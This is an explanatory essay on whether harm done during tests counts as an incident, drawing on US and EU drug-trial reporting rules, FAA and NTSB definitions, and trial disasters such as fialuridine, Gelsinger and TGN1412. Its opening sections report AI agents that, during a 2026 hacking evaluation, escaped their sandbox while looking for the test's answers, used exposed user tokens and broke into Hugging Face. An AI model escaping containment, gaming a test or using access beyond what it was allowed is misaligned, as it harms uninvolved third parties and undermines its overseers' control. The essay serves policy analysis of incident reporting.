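# Harm during drug trials and test flights as precedents for AI test incidents

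## Why does harm done during a test raise a separate question?

Drug companies give new medicines to volunteers, and aircraft makers fly prototypes, to find problems before the public depends on the product. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run evaluations for much the same reason. These tests, run by the developer or an outside tester, measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Failure is a normal and often welcome result of testing. A trial that shows a drug is too toxic at the intended dose has served its purpose, and an engineer would much rather find a weak part in a prototype than in an airliner carrying passengers.

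Some tests also hurt people. The injury is then a useful test result that belongs in the test's records, but it is also the kind of event that companies often have to report to a regulator and that outsiders may want to investigate.

The problem arose in medicine in March 2006, when six healthy young men in London received an experimental antibody called TGN1412. *TGN1412* reports that severe reactions began within minutes. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, reports that some of the men were permanently injured and that an expert inquiry changed how researchers first give new drugs to humans.

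The rocket plane SpaceShipTwo broke up over California during a test flight on 31 October 2014, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not regulate the industries involved. Its report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, gave the probable cause as the builder's failure to protect against a single human error.

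The question became pressing for AI in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents from affecting anything outside the test. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability, and explained that they had been looking for the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026).

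OpenAI also treated the break-in as a measurement. It wrote that the incident implied that capabilities seen in earlier tests also work in real-world settings, which is what an evaluation of hacking ability is meant to measure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), by contrast, describes how the company had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. At that point, it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

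### Findings, near misses and harm

A finding is something a test reveals about its subject while the effects stay where the testers intended. A near miss is an event that did no harm but easily could have. Realised harm is injury or loss to a person, or damage to something outside the plan. A harmful event can still be informative, so calling an event a finding does not settle whether it also caused harm.

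The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates commercial rocket launches, distinguishes anomalies from mishaps. *Organization and Definitions*, in the official online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines an "anomaly" as any condition that deviates from what is standard, normal or expected. Test programmes produce anomalies all the time. A "mishap" is one of a fixed list of more serious outcomes, including death and serious injury. The list also includes events that hurt nobody, such as hazardous debris landing outside the planned area, or a high risk of serious injury to the crew or the public, so the FAA puts some near misses in the same category as injuries. The NTSB puts them in separate categories. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, also in the eCFR, defines an "accident" as an occurrence involving death,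 serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an "incident" as a lesser occurrence that affects or could affect safety.

Drug regulators are stricter about counting harm that could have happened but didn't. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US rule for trials of investigational new drugs, a reaction is life-threatening only if it put the patient at immediate risk of death. A milder reaction does not qualify, even if a more severe form of it would have been deadly. But the rule also requires companies to report animal and laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to humans, even if no one has been harmed.

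People who track AI incidents have not agreed on a line between a near miss and a realised incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events, while the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that harm has happened. The paper lists this boundary among the field's unsolved problems.

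The Hugging Face case shows why it is hard to draw a line between a near miss and harm. In late May, according to OpenAI's later technical report, agents reached the internet without permission, and a team at the company noticed. On 27 June, staff on call examined suspicious network activity by agents in an evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. The break-in followed between 11 and 13 July. One could class the earlier events as near misses and the July ones as harm. But in May some agents had already used exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform, and a strict reader could call that a very small harm.

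### Participants and third parties

The six men in London had volunteered, and the two pilots of SpaceShipTwo were its crew. The falling wreckage injured nobody on the ground. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think the harm to an uninvolved third party is one reason the case struck observers as more real than earlier examples of AI models cheating on tests.

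From here on, a third party is a person or organisation that is neither running a test nor taking part in it. The FAA uses a more exact definition in its rules on who pays for launch damage. In eCFR's *Definitions*, third parties are, broadly, everyone except the rocket's operator, its customers, the contractors of either (including suppliers), the crew and any passengers. Government personnel who help with a launch count as third parties, an oddity with no obvious AI equivalent. Under the same scheme for AI, the developer's staff and any hired testers would be participants. The supplier of the software through which OpenAI's agents escaped would arguably be one too, since OpenAI had chosen to run that software in its test environment. Hugging Face would be a third party on any reading.

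The FAA's mishap list treats damage to an operator's own property differently from damage to other people's. Substantial damage to property that belongs to the launch activity is a mishap only if it was "unplanned", so an operator can decide beforehand to destroy its own rocket without that damage counting as a mishap. Substantial damage to anyone else's property is a mishap even if the operator planned it.

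Consent is the usual reason for treating harm during a test separately. A drug trial volunteer hears about the risks and can refuse them, and a test pilot knows what the job involves, but a bystander gets no such choice. If regulators count harm to people who accepted a risk, it seems they should be at least as ready to count harm to people who did not.

Medical research only partly supports that inference. Some studies deliberately infect volunteers, who could then pass the disease to others. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research*, current US standards set no specific limits on the risks that research may impose on nonparticipants, and do not require their consent. The bioethicist Seema Shah says in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that some types of bystander have scattered protections, but that there is no systematic method for protecting third parties.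 Drug trials are therefore a good precedent for harm to people taking part in a test but a rather poor one for harm to outsiders, for which the rocket rules are more useful.

### Four separate duties

Someone who asks whether a test accident "counts" may want to know whether the company must tell anyone, somebody must find the cause, the test must stop, or anyone must pay. The law on drug trials and test flights treats these as separate duties, which have different triggers and often fall on different people.

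Reporting comes first, and in a US drug trial it is the duty of the sponsor, the company or person legally responsible for the trial. The sponsor must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about, among other things, any suspected adverse reaction that is both serious and unexpected. A medical problem is a suspected adverse reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. It is unexpected if the trial's safety documents do not list it, or do not list it at the specificity or severity observed. Under the eCFR text, the sponsor may deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused anything, which makes it easier to ask for reports while the cause is still uncertain.

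A drug trial sponsor's duty to investigate is broader than its duty to report. It must promptly investigate all the safety information it receives, including information it would never have to report. In aviation, an outside body such as the NTSB can investigate. NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties. They can look into why a wing failed, but under the regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, their purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

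Regulators can stop a test before anyone is injured. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold", an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. The grounds listed in the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include an unreasonable and significant risk to the subjects and a misleading or materially incomplete investigator brochure, the document from which trial doctors learn a drug's known risks. One of the agency's examples is a plan to dose every subject at the same time with a product that has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions, a danger that a regulator can recognize from the written plan.

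Payment is the duty most often missing. The FAA's payment rules define liability as a legal obligation to pay a claim for bodily injury or property damage. Volunteers in American drug trials have no general guarantee of payment. Undark's *For Volunteers Harmed in Clinical Trials, an Imperfect Safety Net* (2023) reports that this makes the United States an outlier among wealthy countries; France, for example, guarantees compensation. A lawyer who has worked for drug companies told Undark that sponsors typically decide who is eligible. They tend to pay, but usually only for treating the injury, not for lost wages or childcare. American rules require sponsors to report a serious unexpected reaction within 15 days, but the person who suffered it may still lose money.

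An invented trial of a migraine pill shows that the duty to report and the duty to pay can arise separately. The brochure lists a severe rash that may need hospital treatment. One volunteer develops that rash and spends two nights in hospital. The reaction is serious but expected, so the sponsor doesn't have to send the FDA a 15-day report unless such rashes have become markedly more common than the brochure indicated. The sponsor must still investigate, and it may have to pay the hospital bill under its own agreements. A month later, a laboratory discovers that the pill badly damages the livers of rats at close to the human dose. Nobody has fallen ill from liver damage, so there is nothing to pay, but the sponsor must report the result within 15 days, and the FDA may well suspend the trial.

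OpenAI's response in July 2026 also included steps related to several of these duties. It published an account, worked with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an assessment of the models' behaviour, and deactivated the unreleased model involved. Arnold and Llerena conclude that US state laws arguably did not require the company to disclose the incident.

### The thesis

The thesis examined here is that harm done during a test still counts as an incident if the test injures someone, damages property the tester had no right to damage, or breaks into a working computer system. This is mainly a claim about reporting and investigation. It does not imply that the tester is liable or that every such test must stop. If a model cheats inside its sandbox and affects nothing outside it, that counts as a test finding rather than an incident.

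Harm to "real systems" needs separate mention because the older rules do not obviously cover it. For launch liability, the eCFR limits property damage to tangible property. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models. Under the FAA's wording, that access probably does not count as property damage. Either the precedents must be extended to cover computer intrusion, or AI tests need a category of harm that rocket and drug tests did not.

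Arnold and Llerena would go further than the thesis. They think reporting should not wait for harm, because its purpose is to produce information that nobody has yet, and a law that requires reports only after mass injury will mostly produce reports of what everyone already knows. This is a strong argument for counting near misses as well, but that step needs its own support. The thesis sets a minimum that someone who rejects reports of near misses could still accept.

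The strongest evidence against the thesis would be a mature regime, with its own regulator and a long record of serious accidents, that exempts injuries or damage to outsiders simply because they happened in a test. Partial exemptions are harder to judge. The migraine volunteer's rash was real harm, but it was exempt from the 15-day report because the sponsor had already described that reaction in the brochure. Without that warning, the same reaction in the same trial would have been reportable, so the exemption depends on prior disclosure and not on experimental status. An exemption that also covered unforeseen injuries, or harm to people outside the test, would be much harder to reconcile with the thesis.

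Another argument against requiring developers to report test harm is that they might test less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty applies only when a company assesses its risks, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. They would fix this by setting a legal minimum. If developers still tested less, the reporting duty could leave the public less safe than before, even if every precedent supported it.

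## What must be reported when a drug under trial harms someone?

Before an American company gives an unapproved drug to people, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. During the trial, the regulation 21 CFR 312.32 governs what the company must report about harm. It has no general exemption for injuries that happen because the drug is still experimental. As the trial's sponsor, the company must determine how serious each injury is, whether the trial's documents already listed it, and whether the drug appears to have caused it.

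### Three tests for an injury

The widest category is the adverse event, which covers any medical problem that arises when someone uses a drug, even if the drug did not cause it. The only link needed is timing, according to FDA's *Safety Reporting Requirements for INDs and BA/BE Studies* (2012), a guide for companies and trial doctors. An abnormal blood test, flu or an overdose would all qualify. The agency withdrew the guide in December 2025 and issued two new ones, but the regulation has not changed since 2010 and the guide's examples are still useful.

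Most adverse events appear only in the trial's own records and the sponsor's periodic reports. The sponsor must send a fast, or "expedited", report about an individual injury only if the injury is serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug.

Whether harm is "serious" depends on its outcome, not on how much pain it causes. The eCFR text lists death, an immediate risk of death, a new or prolonged hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, and birth defects. A very painful headache may therefore not be serious. Doctors can also count an important medical event as serious, even if none of these outcomes occurs, when it endangers the patient and may need treatment to prevent one of them. A convulsion that doesn't lead to a hospital stay may qualify.

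The sponsor decides whether a reaction is unexpected by comparing it with the investigator brochure. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. A reaction is also unexpected if the sponsor has only predicted it. For example, ACE inhibitors, a family of blood pressure drugs, sometimes cause a dangerous swelling called angioedema, and the brochure for a new one should warn of it. The first case in the trial is still unexpected, because nobody had yet seen angioedema with that particular drug. The exemption for listed harms therefore covers only reactions that the sponsor has already linked to this drug and recorded.

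The causal test requires evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event, but not proof. One case is enough if the injury is rare and typical of drug reactions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. If the injury is uncommon in the people taking the drug but not typical of drug reactions, such as a torn tendon, one case may be enough, but the sponsor will often need several. For common illnesses, the sponsor has to compare how often they occur in people who take the drug and people who do not.

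Different people apply the three tests. An event is serious if either the sponsor or the investigator (the doctor running the trial at a particular site) thinks it is. The sponsor checks the brochure and makes the causal judgment, and the investigator cannot overrule it in either direction. The FDA's reason is that a sponsor sees reports from many sites and knows the drug better than any one doctor. But this means the company with the most to lose decides whether its own drug is to blame. As a partial safeguard, investigators must immediately tell the sponsor about nearly every serious adverse event, even when they think the drug had nothing to do with it, and give their own opinion on the cause, so the sponsor cannot easily claim it was never told.

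### Deadlines and recipients

The sponsor must send an expedited report to the FDA and all participating investigators within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. Participating investigators include every doctor the sponsor supplies with the drug, including those in its other trials and in other countries. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must also notify the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information.

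The 7-day period starts when the sponsor first receives the information, so the sponsor must decide within those seven days whether a reaction qualifies. The 15-day period starts only once the sponsor has decided that a reaction qualifies. It could therefore spend a month deciding and still have 15 days to report, although a month might breach its separate duty to review safety information promptly. *IND Application Reporting*, a summary on FDA's website, counts both periods from first receipt, which would remove the extra time, but the regulation is the binding text.

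When a sponsor reports a reaction, it must also identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them, so that the FDA can tell if a liver injury, for example, is the fourth reported. It must send follow-up information as soon as it has any, and answer the agency's requests for more data within 15 days. If the sponsor first decides that an event is not reportable and later finds that it is, it has 15 days from that finding to report it.

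In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. If a patient's injury may need an expedited report, the sponsor ordinarily finds out which one the patient was taking. If it was the placebo, the sponsor usually has nothing to report.

The regulation does not require the sponsor to report harm to volunteers or the public. Volunteers tend to hear about a new danger through a revised consent form or from their own trial doctor.

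### Dangers found before anyone is hurt

An animal or laboratory finding can be reportable by itself, as with the rat livers in the migraine example. The regulation's other examples include signs of cancer, birth defects and genetic damage. The duty to report doesn't depend on who ran the experiment, so a university's published rat study can create it just as the company's own can. A study in humans or a pooled analysis of several studies can also create it.

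Sponsors still have some discretion over what to report. The 2012 guide let them decide that a laboratory result was too preliminary to interpret without repeating the work. The regulation provides a rough check on that discretion, because a reportable finding would ordinarily lead to a change in the trial's plan, consent form or brochure. A company that changed its consent form because of a rabbit study would struggle to argue that the study was too minor to report.

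These findings have their own category. They are neither adverse events nor near misses, because nothing dangerous has happened to a person. A company can therefore be required to report a test result to the regulator without anyone having to call it an incident. The closest AI equivalent is an evaluation in which a model shows a dangerous ability but affects nothing outside the sandbox, a result the thesis treats as a finding. The drug rule is a precedent for making developers report the most worrying findings under a separate heading. It is a weaker precedent for a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use, because the drug rule protects volunteers who are already taking the drug.

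### Harms that need no expedited report of their own

People who run trials have often confused "expected" harms with "anticipated" ones, and the 2012 guide tried to distinguish them. A harm is expected if the brochure lists it as something the drug is suspected of causing. It is anticipated if some people in the trial would probably suffer it even without the drug.

The guide's example is a long osteoporosis trial in elderly patients, some of whom will have heart attacks whether or not they take the drug. A heart attack formally counts as unexpected because the brochure does not list it. But a single heart attack in an elderly patient is little evidence that the drug caused it, so it fails the causal test and the sponsor does not report it individually. Instead, the sponsor should name heart attacks in the trial plan in advance, count them, and periodically compare how often they occur in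 each group. If patients taking the drug have enough extra heart attacks to suggest that the drug is responsible, the sponsor must file an expedited report.

Some trials measure deaths or serious illnesses to find out whether the drug prevents them. The sponsor reports those outcomes as the trial plan specifies. It must still send an individual report if evidence suggests the drug caused a death, for example when someone dies from a severe allergic reaction to the first dose.

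The sponsor is excused only from sending a separate urgent report about a case that would teach the FDA very little. The investigator normally still has to tell the sponsor about a serious reaction that the brochure lists, and the sponsor must send an expedited report if such reactions become more common than the brochure indicated, by a clinically important margin. The FDA can also order fast reports of a listed reaction so that it can monitor the rate. After one case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, for instance, it might ask for reports of milder rashes too.

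### Four events in an invented trial

Suppose a company tests a new gout pill on 800 people for a year, giving half of them a placebo. The brochure lists two side effects, mildly raised liver enzymes and vomiting severe enough to need hospital treatment.

In May a man taking the pill vomits for two days and spends a night in hospital. His reaction is serious and the pill probably caused it, but the brochure lists it. The trial doctor tells the sponsor immediately, and the sponsor adds the case to its count. As with the migraine rash, the sponsor doesn't have to file an expedited report unless such cases have become markedly more frequent.

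A woman dies of liver failure on 1 June, and the sponsor hears about it on 2 June. Liver failure is far worse than raised enzymes, so it counts as unexpected. Liver injury is also typical of drug reactions, so a single case can be enough evidence to suspect the drug. The sponsor breaks the blind and learns that she was taking the pill. It must notify the FDA by 9 June. If it determines on 5 June that the death qualifies for an expedited report, it must send that report to the FDA and all the investigators by 20 June.

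In July a participant breaks his leg in a car crash. The injury counts as serious because he spends a week in hospital, and as unexpected because the drug's brochure does not list car crashes. But the sponsor does not report it, because nothing connects the crash to the pill. If by autumn nine people on the pill have crashed and only one on the placebo, the difference might be evidence that the pill makes people drowsy. If the sponsor concluded that it was, it would have 15 days from then to report the finding.

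On 3 August a laboratory tells the sponsor that pregnant rabbits given the pill, at close to the human dose, had malformed young. The sponsor's scientists review the data and decide on 10 August that the result suggests a significant risk to people. The sponsor must get a report to the FDA and the investigators by 25 August, even if no one in the trial is pregnant.

The July crash also shows a limit of the regulation. Suppose the participant hit another car and injured its driver, who had never taken the pill. The definition of a life-threatening event refers to "the patient or subject", and the rules are designed around people who take the drug, so the other driver's injury fits them poorly, even if the pill caused it.

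### Ethics boards and risks to "others"

Investigators have another duty that comes closer to covering the other driver. Under 21 CFR 312.66, they must promptly report all unanticipated problems involving risk to human subjects "or others" to an institutional review board (IRB). The IRB is an ethics committee that must approve every American drug trial of this kind and oversees the research once it has begun.

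This duty is also wider than the sponsor's because it covers problems that the drug is not suspected of causing. The 2012 guide mentions breaches of privacy, faults in the consent process, injuries from a screening procedure, and harm during a washout, when volunteers stop their usual medicine before the trial drug begins. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) makes clear that the sponsor's rule does not require a report of an injury if the patient has not yet been given a drug. The agency may, however, ask for reports of serious injuries from an invasive procedure, such as a kidney biopsy, that patients undergo only because they are in the trial. The drug rules therefore cover some harm caused by the testing itself, though mostly through the ethics board.

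The words "or others" are the nearest thing in these rules to a duty to report harm to third parties. They seem to cover a toddler who swallows a participant's pills, and the driver in the gout trial if the pill contributed to the crash. Boards must have procedures for reporting such problems to the FDA, so the FDA should eventually find out. But the rule sets no number of days, and it depends on an investigator noticing harm to someone who is not a patient. The boards' power to suspend research is narrower. 21 CFR 56.113 lets them act when a trial breaks their requirements or is associated with unexpected serious harm "to subjects". It doesn't mention harm to others, as the reporting rule does, which fits Seema Shah's remark that bystanders have only scattered protections.

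### Stopping the trial

A report does not stop a trial by itself. After the liver death, the sponsor might add monthly blood tests and exclude people with a history of liver disease, and the FDA might accept that. If it does not, it can impose a clinical hold under 21 CFR 312.42. Agency staff first try to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The agency can order the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. During a hold, no new volunteers may start on the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The trial resumes only when the agency agrees.

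If a sponsor concludes that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk to the volunteers, 21 CFR 312.56 requires the sponsor itself to end the affected trials within five working days.

The FDA therefore doesn't have to prove that the drug killed anyone before it acts. A regulator can act that early only if it already has power over the test, which the FDA has because a company needs an IND before it can begin.

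### The European rules

The European Union has much the same requirements under Regulation 536/2014, which began to apply in January 2022. An investigator normally has 24 hours to tell the sponsor about a serious adverse event. The sponsor must then report suspected unexpected serious adverse reactions to a database run by the European Medicines Agency, within 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening and within 15 days if it was not. Both periods run from the day the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction, which is a more definite starting point than the one in the American 15-day rule.

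A separate article covers unexpected events that are not drug reactions of this kind but still change the balance of benefit and risk. These could include alarming results from an animal study. The sponsor has 15 days to report such an event to the countries where the trial is running. Those countries can suspend the trial, withdraw its authorisation or make the sponsor change the trial.

Under international guidelines that the EU has adopted, a case can be reportable if either the investigator or the sponsor suspects that the drug caused the harm, whereas the FDA leaves that judgment to the sponsor. A company running one trial in both the EU and the US may therefore have to report a case in the EU that the FDA would prefer not to receive.

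### Too many reports

American sponsors have long sent the FDA more reports than it wants. The agency gave this as a main reason for rewriting the rule in *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010). Companies had been reporting serious events even when there was little reason to think the drug was responsible, which may have complicated or delayed the discovery of real dangers. The 2012 guide described typical cases, such as deaths of cancer patients that were probably due to the cancer, and strokes in elderly people. Many sponsors had apparently taken the old phrase "reasonable possibility" to cover anything the drug could conceivably have caused.

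The new rule required evidence of a causal link and had sponsors assess common illnesses by comparing groups. It also required sponsors to report more kinds of information quickly, including significant findings from other human studies and known reactions that had become more frequent. The FDA was trying to cut down on useless reports while getting more of the informative ones.

Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and colleagues at the FDA later checked whether it had worked. For *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), they took a random sample of 160 expedited reports from 2015 and found that only 22 (14%) were informative. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) gives the breakdown. More than half of the 160 reports concerned reactions already listed in the drug's documents. Only 38 passed all three tests,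 and 16 of those described events anticipated in such patients even without the drug.

The sample was small, and sampling error alone means the true share of useful reports could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%, though even 20% would be poor. The reports had gone to the FDA's cancer office, whose trials enrol very sick people, so other fields may do better. The office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number rose slightly after the new rule. If 14% is typical, its staff had to read about 15,000 unhelpful reports a year to find about 2,400 useful ones.

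In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often. The study blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability and unclear thresholds for group comparisons. Fear of liability seems especially important, because a sponsor loses only a little time by sending a needless report but may have to defend itself in court for withholding one that mattered. A sharper definition does not change that. Over-reporting is a real drawback of a duty like this, but it is weak evidence against having the duty at all, since the rule did not require most of the useless reports in the sample.

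When the FDA announced its final guidance for sponsors, it said it had revised the recommended methods for comparing groups so that sponsors would less often need to learn which patients were on the drug (FDA, 2025). It also added advice for small drug programmes and rare diseases.

The companion guidance for investigators may increase the number of reports sent to ethics boards. It treats any information that meets the criteria for an expedited report as an unanticipated problem, which the investigator must send to the board. UC Irvine's list of what boards must now review includes animal and laboratory findings. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had been telling its own researchers to forward only the reports that mattered to their study. NIH asked the FDA whether it had understood the change correctly, and its *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB* now tells researchers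 to send them all.

The University of California asked the FDA to reconsider in *UC Comments on FDA Guidance Document* (2026). Previously, an event went to the board only if it was unexpected, possibly related to the research, and suggested an increased risk that called for some change to the trial. The university expects the new approach to overwhelm its boards and make signs of real danger harder to spot. The FDA's position would be reasonable if sponsors sent only the reports the regulation requires, because those should be few and important. If sponsors keep reporting as they did in the 2015 sample, a board will receive about six uninformative reports for every useful one.

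## What did the worst drug trial injuries show about late or missing reports?

Sponsors can send the FDA thousands of useless reports and still send the one that matters late or not at all. In four trials between 1993 and 2016, people who had agreed to take an experimental drug died or were badly injured. These cases should show whether their agreement, or the drug's experimental status, excused anyone from reporting or investigating harm.

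### Fialuridine and the deaths that had other explanations

Hepatitis B is a viral infection that can slowly destroy the liver. In the spring of 1993, NIH researchers began giving fialuridine, a promising new treatment, to 15 patients. The drug company Eli Lilly sponsored the trial, and each patient was due to receive 24 weeks of treatment. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), an independent study commissioned by the US health secretary, describes eight encouraging weeks, with mild side effects and a steep fall in the virus. Then the side effects grew worse, and on 25 June one patient's liver failed. The researchers stopped the trial the next day, but the drug kept causing damage after patients stopped taking it. Seven became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two probably survived only because they received liver transplants.

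All seven had taken the drug for at least nine weeks. Patients in earlier trials had mostly taken it for two to four weeks, and several had died in the months that followed. Each death had a believable explanation other than the drug. In one trial of 43 people with HIV, most of whom also had hepatitis B, three of the four who took a second course died within six months. One had an inflamed pancreas and was taking an HIV drug known to cause that. The other two died of liver failure, and both already had severe liver disease. The researchers heard about only two of the three deaths.

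The researchers also misread blood tests. Damaged liver cells release enzymes into the blood, so rising enzyme levels are normally a warning. In hepatitis B, they can also mean that the immune system is clearing the virus, which doctors call a flare. The researchers saw enzymes rise while the virus disappeared, took this as a sign of success, and did not count it as a serious or unexpected adverse event.

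The FDA knew about the clearest warning before the 1993 fialuridine trial began. Patient 4D, a 59-year-old man, took the drug for 28 days in August 1992, fell ill in October and died in January 1993. By then he had also had gallbladder surgery and taken several other medicines, and a liver sample from the time of the surgery looked much like those from before his treatment. The researchers were still suspicious enough to discuss his death with the sponsor, their ethics board and the FDA before starting the new trial. They told the new patients in person that fialuridine might have killed him, although the consent form did not list death as a risk.

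An FDA task force later reviewed three earlier trials and found ten illnesses or deaths that the drug might have caused. The researchers and sponsors had attributed none of them to the drug. According to the FDA's proposal for new rules, *Adverse Experience Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1994), they had found a plausible cause for each event separately. Nobody had considered the events together and asked whether the drug could explain them all. Sponsors had to report an event quickly only if they thought the drug might be responsible, so when they misjudged the cause, no urgent report was required. Some of the events did reach the FDA in annual reports, attributed to other causes.

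The Institute of Medicine committee thought the task force had overinterpreted past events. It accepted only patient 4D as a clear case. The patients who died in 1993 had unremarkable enzyme levels, so earlier enzyme rises would have been a poor guide to this kind of poisoning. The committee also compared the deaths in each trial with the number expected from the patients' illnesses. Only the 1993 trial stood out, and all its deaths came after the researchers had stopped it. The committee found no negligence by the researchers or sponsors, and judged that the care met or exceeded the standards of the time. The FDA was harsher, saying that NIH had missed warning signs and had not reported incidents promptly, according to The Pharma Letter's *New US FDA rules on reporting adverse events*. NIH replied that nobody could have predicted the toxicity.

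The committee's statistics make it doubtful that better reporting would have saved the five patients, but they don't address the task force's narrower complaint that no one had looked at the cases together. Other useful information arrived late. In March and April 1993 Eli Lilly gave small doses to 16 healthy volunteers, and two of them had raised liver enzymes that could not have been hepatitis B flares, because neither had the virus. The volunteers' blood samples stayed in a freezer until a more sensitive test was ready in June. It showed that the body took 28 to 30 hours to clear half the drug, against an earlier estimate of one to four hours. The committee thought that having this information sooner might have made the NIH researchers warier, though probably not enough to stop a treatment that seemed to be working.

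The FDA proposed that sponsors report all deaths and serious events every six months, whatever the apparent cause. Sponsors would have to assume that the drug was responsible and then try to show that it was not. The committee objected that most drugs for serious diseases would look terrible under that assumption. The FDA withdrew the proposal in its *Expedited Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1997), after commenters argued that the existing rules protected people in all but the most unusual cases. It kept the new deadlines of 7 and 15 calendar days, so the first rule change after the five deaths gave sponsors slightly longer to report than the old limits of 3 and 10 working days. Since 2010, the FDA has required group comparisons, which bring back part of the task force's idea.

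### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing pause

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare inherited disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. The trial was meant to test safety, and successive groups received larger doses. Seventeen patients had taken part before him, and he was in the highest-dose group, according to Scientific American. He died of multiple organ failure on 17 September, four days after the injection.

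Before Gelsinger died, the FDA had not received reports that two monkeys had died and a third had suffered liver damage. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* dates the university's report on the deaths to 27 October 1999, nearly a year after the animal study had ended and 40 days after Gelsinger died. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000), the researchers said the results were less relevant because the two dead monkeys belonged to unrelated studies and the third had received a far larger dose than any patient. The FDA still raised the matter in its warning letter.

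Some earlier patients had also reacted badly. The trial plan required the researchers to halt the study if even one patient developed a grade III (severe) toxicity. In a notice to James Wilson, who led the study, the FDA found that he had not stopped it after patients developed liver enzyme rises of that grade. All four patients in the fourth dose group had grade III reactions, and Wilson's institute did send the agency a report about them. But before every previous dose increase, it had also spoken to the FDA and obtained permission to continue. According to another FDA letter, this time it raised the dose without speaking to the agency first.

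The researchers reported some of the human reactions but carried on when their own plan required them to stop. In a letter covered by Seachrist (2000), the FDA also accused Wilson of breaking the trial agreement by not reporting adverse reactions immediately. At a public meeting in December 1999, the team admitted that it should have told the FDA sooner, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999). Wilson denied that human error had caused the death.

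The late reports and the failure to halt the trial seem to matter more in Gelsinger's case than in the fialuridine case. A pause after the fourth group would have come before Gelsinger was treated and given the FDA a chance to refuse the next dose increase, though nobody can know whether it would have refused.

The FDA put all the institute's gene therapy trials on hold. The government alleged that regulators had been given false statements about the study. The researchers and hospitals denied this, according to Relias Media's *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death*. In 2005 the university agreed to pay the government more than $517,000, and a children's hospital that had helped with the trial agreed to pay more than $514,000. The settlement was not an admission of guilt, according to American Medical News (2005). The university had to strengthen its ethics board's oversight and train its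 investigators, and the three researchers named in the case accepted restrictions on their future work.

### TGN1412 and the ten-minute gap

No one had taken the drug before the London antibody trial, so there were no earlier bad reactions in people to report. On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit gave TGN1412 to six men and a placebo to two others, about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, but the antibody, which activates immune cells, set off severe inflammation in all six men who received it. They needed intensive care, and all survived.

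The short gaps between doses increased the harm because each man received the drug before staff could see how the previous man reacted. If a unit doses someone every ten minutes and takes half an hour to recognise a reaction, four people will have had the drug. If it takes an hour, seven will have. With a full day between the first person, whom researchers call the sentinel, and the second, only one will have. Staggered dosing doesn't make a drug safer, but it can limit the injuries to one person instead of six.

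The British medicines regulator suspended the trial and investigated. It found that the unit had followed the approved plan and that no mistake in making or giving the antibody explained the reactions. The most likely cause was a drug effect that the animal tests had not predicted. The government still appointed an expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff, which recommended dosing one person first and watching long enough to see a reaction. European guidelines on first trials in humans followed in 2007.

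Prompt reporting could not have protected the six men, since everything happened within hours. It could only protect people in later trials.

### BIA 10-2474 and the sixth dose

Ten years later a French company, Biotrial, tested a drug called BIA 10-2474 in Rennes for the Portuguese drug maker Bial. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance in the body. The government inspectors d'Autume and Duhamel reconstructed the trial in *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (2016). Groups of healthy volunteers first took single doses, rising from 0.25 to 100 milligrams. Twelve people then took the drug with and without food. In the last stage, new groups took it daily for ten days, at doses that rose from 2.5 to 20 milligrams and then to 50. In all, 90 people received the drug, according to AFP's *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016).

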